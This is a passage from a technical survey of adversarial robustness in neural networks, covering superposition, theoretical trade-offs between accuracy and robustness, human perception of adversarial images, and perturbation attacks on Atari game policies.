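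At all four levels of sparsity that he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features. At the two highest levels, an ordinary network kept all 100. Given the data, the match between dropped and non-robust features was almost inevitable. An attack could move the input by 10% of the average input length, or at least 0.9, while a non-robust feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase any of the 70 features or fake it at several times its normal strength. Dropping them also added little error, because the network's task was to rebuild its input, and missing a feature at 0.2 adds only 1/900 as much squared error as missing one at 6.

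Elimadi acknowledges that his features only approximate those of Ilyas and colleagues, which help to predict a label, since his networks have no labels. The four sparsity levels also come from a narrow range, chosen because adversarial training consistently makes a difference there.

Even so, the result weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments. They treat the fall in superposition after adversarial training as evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable. In Elimadi's data, the 70 features are easy to attack because they are faint, and they would be just as faint if each had its own dimension. Once the network drops them, superposition falls as a side effect. The same may be true of ResNet18. Experiments that change the amount of superposition directly are therefore better evidence that interference causes vulnerability, but they exist only for toy models and networks with artificially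 narrow layers.

### Interference and predictive features

Superposition is a way of storing features, while Ilyas and colleagues focus on which features predict the label and how easily an attacker can reverse them. A network can have either problem without the other. The imaginary watermark reader stores a single feature, so nothing interferes with it, but a tiny perturbation still reverses its answers. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the evidence for each class is reliable and a network with enough dimensions is robust, so the vulnerability comes from superposition. They add that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label.

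Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also explains the relabelling experiments, because adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Interference alone can't explain those results. A new network can learn to recognise real frogs from perturbations labelled "frog" only if those perturbations contain evidence of frogs, and not just traces of ships, which happen to overlap with frogs inside the attacked network.

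Under the attack formula, an attack always adds evidence for the target class, but it may change the evidence for an unrelated class more. If seven classes have evenly spaced directions in a plane, an attack from one class to its neighbour changes the target's evidence by 0.38 units and that of one unrelated class by 0.85. The first change passes the prediction test, because that evidence predicts the target label on ordinary inputs, but the second fails it. An attack through superposition can therefore partly reverse predictive features and partly use signals that have nothing to do with either class. Superposition may be the mechanism behind some of the vulnerability that Ilyas and colleagues describe, but it also produces vulnerability that their account does not cover.

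### A defect or the cost of an efficient code

A layer with 20 units can store 100 features only if they overlap, so removing all the overlap would mean losing 80 of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited training data, so it is not a kind of overfitting. Bereska and colleagues compare it to lossy compression, which accepts some distortion to store more. Interference from this overlap belongs to a brittle solution under the removal test, because removing it would make the network worse at its task.

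This argument holds only where a network is short of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without a narrow layer, using an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. These networks had 384 dimensions available for ten classes, but with the strongest penalty, almost all the variation in their outputs was in six. As the networks used fewer dimensions, the predicted pattern of interference became much clearer, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The classes overlapped even though the networks had enough units to keep them separate. If a weaker penalty gave the same accuracy with less interference, the additional vulnerability would be a defect of the training method.

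The toy models of Gorton and Lewis also suggest that some interference is avoidable, since networks with similar numbers of features per dimension differed in robustness. If a network could arrange its features more safely without losing any, it is more vulnerable than superposition requires. Superposition is efficient in the sense that it lets a layer of a given width store more sparse features, but Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that it saves parameters or computation, or helps networks generalise.

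## Whether brittleness is the price of accuracy

Calling a brittle solution efficient implies that a robust one would require some sacrifice. In a crowded layer the tradeoff is clear, because avoiding interference means storing fewer features. A whole network might have to be less accurate, train on more data or be larger. If robustness requires none of these, the vulnerability of ordinary networks is a design fault.

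### One strong feature and a thousand weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a problem that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the features are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

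With $p=0.95$, $d=1000$ and $\eta=0.1$, the strong feature $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature, like the pixel values in the watermark example, has a mean of 0.1 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. It is right only 54% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't reverse the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$.

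The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then the robust accuracy against an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, this is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99.9% standard accuracy can have at most 1.9% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 19% at 99% standard accuracy and to 76% at 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both standard and robust accuracy.

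The reason is that the attack makes the weak features look as if they came from the other class. In most attacked inputs, the strong feature is right and the weak ones point the other way. The features also conflict in 5% of unaltered inputs, where the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases. If it follows the strong feature in a share $q$ of conflicts, it errs on $0.05q$ of unaltered inputs and is right on $0.95q$ of attacked ones, which gives the factor of 19.

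More data does not remove the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution. The training method determines where a classifier falls on it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are slightly more informative, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

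The conflict between accuracy and robustness in this problem depends on the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect on both measures. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object that the attacker in this problem changes the true label. Under the problem's probabilities, the odds are about 25 million to one that a typical attacked input in the example above belongs to the other class, so a classifier that keeps the original label is choosing the far less likely class.

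The theorem gives a trade-off for photographs only to the extent that robust features leave the label in doubt. People decide the labels of photographs, and a dog with a cat's watermark is still a dog. If the visible features settle the label, the strong feature is in effect always right and the trade-off disappears. Robust features may sometimes leave the label in doubt, however. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use features that people ignore. In Go there is no reason in principle to expect a trade-off, since perfect play holds up against every opponent. For policies attacked through their observations, any trade-off has to be measured.

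### Are the classes far enough apart?

A robust and accurate classifier cannot exist if images from different classes are too close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distances, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, were:

| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Usual budget, for comparison |
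|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, so an attacker cannot turn images from two different classes into the same image.

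Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists for separated classes. It gives each image the label of the class that contains the nearest possible image. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. A perturbation of size up to $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the image's own class is still at least as close as any other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

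This refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets, if the measured images represent their classes well. But it is little evidence that anyone can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust, because the proof uses the set of all possible images of each class, which nobody has. Separation is also a weak condition in the L-infinity norm, because two pictures count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot. Apart from near-duplicates, CIFAR-10 would be just as separated if someone assigned its labels at random, even though there would be no pattern to learn.

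The training results suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 99.8% of the unaltered training images and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, they added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stability under attack. Standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, though an ordinary network with dropout still had higher standard accuracy, at 96.66%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training.

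### Attacks that stay among realistic images

More accurate networks are not always more fragile. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller perturbations. On one of its fitted curves, the perturbation's L-infinity size falls from about 0.033 at 70% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. Stutz and colleagues object that these networks differed in design as well as accuracy. In their own experiments, they kept the network and training method fixed and changed accuracy by varying the number of training images from 250 to 40,000.

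One study's main dataset consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, rotates, scales and slants at random. The researchers therefore knew exactly which images were possible, and could attack a network by changing a letter's position or slant instead of its pixels. With more training images, the networks made fewer errors both on ordinary test images and on images altered this way. The improvement on altered images is nearly inevitable, since they are themselves valid letters that could appear in a test set. Ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before, so the networks did not become less robust as they became more accurate.

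Ordinary attacks almost always moved images out of the set of possible images, in a direction nearly perpendicular to it. Stutz and colleagues think this is why adversarial training often lowers accuracy, since the network has to learn its actual task and also how to handle noise patterns that never occur in real images. With 1.5 to 2 times as much data, adversarial training matched the standard accuracy of ordinary training. This comparison favours adversarial training, because an ordinary network would also improve with the extra data, but it does suggest that the loss of accuracy is partly due to a lack of data.

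### The price in data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning a robust classifier can require much more data than learning an accurate one. The proof uses two classes, each a spherical Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ or $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$. The standard deviation in every direction is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

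Suppose there are 10,000 input values. Each averages $+1$ or $-1$ in one class and the opposite in the other, with a standard deviation of 3. A learner takes a single labelled example and uses its values, multiplied by the label, as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input, the score averages 10,000 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 25,000. An attacker who shifts every input value by 0.5 can therefore lower the score by about 12,600, which makes nearly every answer wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels. An attack of the same size then lowers the score by only about 5,700, and the classifier stays right.

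The theorem says that no cleverer method can avoid this. If $\theta$ is random and the points have the full spread, any learner with at most

$$n= c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong on average, where $\varepsilon$ is the L-infinity budget and $c$ a constant. One example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. For a fixed budget, robustness therefore needs more data by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, which would be about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image if the constants were equal to one.

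In the worked example, more than half of the damage comes from noise in the weights, which has no predictive value and so counts as a malfunction under the prediction test. More data makes the classifier both more accurate and more robust. The result therefore shows that robustness can require a lot of data, but not that brittleness is useful.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and needs no extra data. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found that adding this rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness.

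*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a more extreme theorem about a family of problems in which a single fragile feature always gives the label, so a learner easily reaches 100% standard accuracy. Robust features also determine the label completely, but by a function that differs from problem to problem. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every problem in the family, yet any learner's robust accuracy averages below 51%. The family is artificial, but it shows why Yang and colleagues' proof that a robust classifier exists does not settle whether anyone can find one from a limited number of examples.

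### The price in size

Fitting $n$ training examples generally takes about $n$ adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly can take about $nd$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output changes as its input moves. Apart from logarithmic factors, a function $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits the data must satisfy

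$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels and $\kappa$ is how far the average squared training error is below that noise. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $p=n$ means 50,000 parameters and a steepness of order $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. Keeping the steepness constant takes about 154 million parameters.

The proof begins with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. On high-dimensional data such a function is nearly constant, so the chance that it fits $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

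The law rests on three assumptions. The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must change the function only a little. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, or be a mixture of groups that each satisfy it. The labels must contain noise that the function partly fits.

The assumption about noise limits how far the law can explain brittle solutions. Fitting noise in the training labels does not make a function more accurate on new inputs, as with Nakkiran's network that memorised mislabelled black and white squares. Small networks need the steepness described by the law only to memorise noise, so stopping training before they fit the noise avoids it. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge this, and they conjecture that similar laws hold without noise.

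Bubeck and Sellke also compare their law with real networks, though they call the exercise highly speculative. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For ImageNet, the law predicts 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

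Such predictions depend heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, so a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough for a smooth network. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. All these bounds concern how large a smooth network must be, and they don't guarantee that training a larger network will make it robust.

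### Training can pass over a robust network

Ordinary training may not find a robust network even if one exists that is just as accurate. Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) for data in $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They train networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

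Once such a network fits the training data well, its weights approach a solution of the optimality conditions for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

Training thus favours small weights that still classify every example by a clear margin. Frei and colleagues show that every network satisfying these conditions does well on new data but is vulnerable to an L2 perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$. Another network of this type withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ on the same data. Widening the trained network does not help. A single perturbation works on nearly all inputs of a class and on every network trained this way, so attacks transfer between networks.

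In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trace the vulnerability to hidden units that respond to an average of many clusters instead of one each. Suppose there are 50 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half of them in each class, with perpendicular centres of length 100. A rule that finds the nearest centre changes its answer only after a perturbation of about 71. A rule that adds up the 25 centres of each class and checks which sum matches the input better is just as accurate, but a perturbation of about 14 is enough to change its answer. The attacker moves the input slightly away from all 25 centres of its own class and towards all 25 of the other, and the small changes add up.

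The averaging rule is a brittle solution rather than a malfunction, because every centre it uses predicts the label. But it is no more accurate than the robust nearest-centre rule, which counts against the idea that accuracy requires brittleness. The averaging rule is simpler, since two hidden units can compute it, while the nearest-centre rule needs to keep all 50 clusters apart. *Feature Averaging* reports the same tendency in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and suggests that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. Its proofs cover only shallow networks and artificial clusters.

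### How far robustness has come

On CIFAR-10, robust and standard accuracy have risen together since 2017. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 93.68% and 73.71%, a record at the time. Their standard accuracy was still about six points below that of the best ordinary networks, which is close to 100%.

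This progress took a lot of data and computation. The record network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Training against the usual ten-step attack also takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more data but with the same amount of computation, beat the previous record holder of 267 million parameters by about one percentage point.

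To see how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to results from networks and datasets of many sizes:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images, while $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The term $E$ remains however large the network and dataset are. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training recipe, so a better method might need far less computation. No such method had closed the gap by March 2026, when Salvatore and colleagues wrote that networks were still nowhere near as robust as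 human vision.

Some of the remaining errors may not be real errors. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their record network failed under attack, and three members of the team labelled the attacked versions. They averaged about 64% accuracy, some 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the formula levels off. Using GPT-4's labels as well, the team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

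Three people from one team are a very small sample, and the match between the two figures near 90% may be a coincidence. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against attacks designed to fool them. But the study casts doubt on the assumption that every image within 8/255 keeps its label. Part of the apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from scoring networks against labels that people would not give either.

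## Human perception as the standard of error

When a network gives an adversarially altered photograph of a dog another label, that label counts as an error because people still see a dog. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability "a human-centric phenomenon". They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

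### What counts as a mistake

People set the standard when they choose the perturbation budget and decide that the altered picture keeps its label. The network's own standard is partly human too, because people labelled its training images. But the training loss covers only those images, which rarely include a dog with the faint patterns of a frog. They therefore leave open how to label a picture whose visible object and faint patterns disagree, and people label it by the object.

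In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) warn against defining a mistake as any departure from human judgement. Under that definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for people. People can also be wrong, for instance when they have to decide quickly whether a number is prime. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph, and they assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. This assumption is reasonable for small changes, since a photograph taken of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, whatever people see in the altered version. It is less convincing for large changes. When people checked attacked CIFAR-10 images for Bartoldson and colleagues, they could no longer recognise the original class in some of them.

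An error by human standards can come from either a brittle solution or a malfunction, as the imaginary classifiers with the watermark and the corrupted weight show. Experiments on people and animals could add evidence for three separate claims: people share some non-robust features with networks, people have weaknesses of their own, and a weakness found in both people and networks is not a malfunction.

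### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupted visual processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". The researchers created the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, with an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations usually had an L-infinity size of 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice.

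In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance for all three pairs of animals or vegetables. If the perturbation had only degraded the image, it would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other. When one of the labels was correct, people made more errors with the perturbation than with the same perturbation applied upside down.

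Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. By contrast, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks not used to build them. People with no time limit generally still saw the original object.

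The perturbations were also large in L2 length, which Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) calculate as 48.7 in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They cite a demonstration that an attacker allowed perturbations longer than 20 can fool people simply by pasting in the target object. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the perturbations contained something people associate with the target class, but weak evidence that it was a non-robust feature.

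Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 artificial images that AlexNet had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and asked them to guess AlexNet's label. People chose between that label and a random one from the same set, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. In another experiment, people instead said what each image looked like, choosing from all 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

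That 90% is the share of people who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* On average, people matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested how much the agreement between people and the network depended on the choice of labels. They used ten of the images, with four labels for each and 100 people in each condition. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. In another condition, the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, the network labelled an image of a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement then fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so people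 had mostly been making educated guesses from colour and shape.

Most of these images contained visible patterns and were not slightly altered photographs, so they provide little evidence about non-robust features. In an experiment closer to the usual attack, Zhou and Firestone showed people altered handwritten digits and did not let them choose the original digit. People picked the network's answer 16% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

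Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and gave people unlimited time. In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. People picked the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. Both versions showed the same object, so it couldn't guide the choice. With L-infinity limits from 2/255 to 16/255 on the perturbations, people chose the version altered toward the class they were asked about roughly 55% to 57% of the time. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found small biases.

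Even at a budget of 2/255, people chose the expected version 52% of the time, reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time, so the effect on people, measured from chance, was roughly one-eighteenth as large. People also made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even at 16/255.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The effect sizes support a weak shared sensitivity, but the patterns need not be non-robust features. In the earlier two-feature example, an attack that reversed the fragile feature B also slightly shifted the robust feature A, and people who compare two nearly identical pictures may be responding to a similar shift. Participants preferred perturbations from transformers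 to those from convolutional networks, and the transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities by attacking a network trained on the deterministically relabelled images. Because every dog image in that set is labelled "frog", an attack towards "frog" should add non-robust frog features but robust dog features. If the altered pictures still looked slightly more like frogs to people, that would be much stronger evidence that people also respond to non-robust features.

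### Attacks aimed at biological vision

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to a picture, so Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used gradients from adversarially trained networks instead. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The perturbations had L2 lengths of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

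Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers. A second ResNet-50 was trained to resist perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. When its perturbations had a norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, with the change limited to the same size, had no such effect. In follow-up tests, viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

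Some of these answers may not have been errors. If most people see a cat in a picture the attacker made from a dog, it may now be a picture of a cat by human standards. The attacker's budget was also above 20, where pasting in an object becomes possible. The experiment is better evidence that modest changes can alter what people see than that people misread the pictures.

The features involved were also fairly robust. The network used for the attack had been trained to withstand perturbations of length 3, and the strongest effects on people took perturbations ten times as long. It typically took about twice as large a perturbation to disrupt people as much as a robust network of the same type. This suggests that people share more features with robust networks than with ordinary ones, and it fits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks rely on patterns that mean little to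 people.

Guo and colleagues found more direct signs of fragility in the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Over six days, they fitted a network to the recorded responses, used it to design perturbations for each site, showed the results to the monkey, and improved the network with the new recordings. They measured the sensitivity of site $i$ as

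$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes neurons comparable with units in a network.

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients. On average, a perturbation of length 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. People trying to detect perturbations of length 1 were right 51% of the time, when guessing would have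 given 50%.

This is the best evidence here that biological vision has weaknesses. But a change in one site's response isn't a recognition error, and the monkey was only looking at the pictures, not naming them. Guo and colleagues suggest that later processing may correct these disturbances by combining many neurons, or that primate recognition may be less robust than people think.

The argument from errors under random noise gives another reason to suspect that people have hidden weaknesses. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people tolerate random perturbations of length up to about 30. If such noise made a person misclassify a picture once in a million times, and the boundary between categories were flat, then a perturbation of length about 0.4 in the right direction would be enough to cause an error. But nobody knows how flat human boundaries are, and finding such an error would take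 a far better model of that person's vision.

Later work tests how well robust networks can serve as that model. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) examines models fitted to scans of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It favours models based on robust networks, but notes that the effect of targeted perturbations on actual brain responses is unknown.

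Robust networks still differ from people in how they categorize images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which divided two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. One might confidently label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier. But a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

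The average for the four classifiers had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each human answer, so the informative result is that none of the four did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks among the 17 did not agree with people significantly more.

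These pictures were also unfair to the networks in one respect, because the search for them targeted networks and never a particular person. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have similar weaknesses that nobody has been able to target.

### When a shared weakness is not a malfunction

Even a weakness that people and networks clearly shared could be a defect in both. Every human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The blind spot does not help anyone recognise objects, and octopus eyes lack one. To count a shared weakness as a brittle solution, researchers need evidence that the computation behind the error also produces correct answers.

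*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) provides such evidence for a model whose connections follow a map of the fly's visual system. The model's task is to detect approaching objects that might hit it. The study compares adversarial textures with reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern also switches between light and dark and seems to move backwards. Both exploit the same method of detecting motion, known as the Hassenstein–Reichardt correlation. In a simple form, a detector compares the signals $A$ and $B$ from two neighbouring points, using a short delay $\tau$:

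$$R=A(t-\tau)B(t)-B(t-\tau)A(t)$$

Suppose a bright patch moves from the first point to the second. Then $A(t-\tau)=1$ and $B(t)=1$, the other two signals are zero, and $R=1$, which correctly indicates motion from $A$ to $B$. If the patch turns dark on the way, $B(t)$ and $R$ both become $-1$, which indicates the opposite direction. The detector works as before, but it relies on moving objects keeping their contrast, as they usually do, and in the illusion the contrast changes.

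In the fly model, changing this correlation alone could cause or reverse the errors. Removing it would also stop the detector from recognising motion correctly, so the weakness comes from a brittle solution. However, this result covers only one motion task in a model, and experiments on people have not identified the computation behind their much smaller biases.

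## Policies attacked through what they observe

An attacker can mislead a policy by altering the screen image it receives from a video game, or by moving an opposing robot's body into positions the policy handles badly. These attacks are harder to explain than attacks on image classifiers, because nobody has a list of correct actions to compare with the policy's.

### Altered screens

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy receives the last four frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images, with brightness values from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues trained the policies with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN estimates each action's total future reward, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest estimate.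 TRPO and A3C adjust the probabilities of the actions directly.

The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves an input away from the correct answer. Since no correct answer was available, Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's preferred action was correct. A DQN policy takes one action with certainty, so its gradient is zero for almost every input. So they converted its Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack.

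Changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut a policy's score by half or more. Image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frame would erase a change this small. A real attacker would need access to the numbers inside the system, but the result shows how sensitive the policies are. DQN policies were generally the most vulnerable.

The attack did even more damage when it concentrated the same total change in a few pixels. The four frames contain 28,224 values, so an average change of 0.001 can switch about 28 of them from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. The ball's position is useful for playing Pong, so this attack exploited a predictive feature, although a visible one.

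Attacks also transferred between policies. Each policy collects its own training data by playing, so two training runs see different frames even in the same game. Perturbations built on one policy still lowered the scores of others trained from different random starts. They worked less well on policies trained with a different algorithm, but scores still dropped significantly in most games. This is evidence against the idea that the attacks rely on accidental flaws in individual networks. However, all the policies had the same architecture, so they could have shared a flaw.

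An attacker doesn't have to alter every frame. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked an A3C policy for Pong, again with a budget of 0.001. Altering every tenth frame was not very effective. They did far more damage by altering frames only when the policy's estimate of future reward was high, which means that the policy was close to winning a point. The two attacks altered about the same number of frames per game, on average 125 for the first and 120 for the second.

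Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and adding it to the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, so the perturbation's effect does not depend on the exact positions of the ball and paddles.

### The state-adversarial decision process

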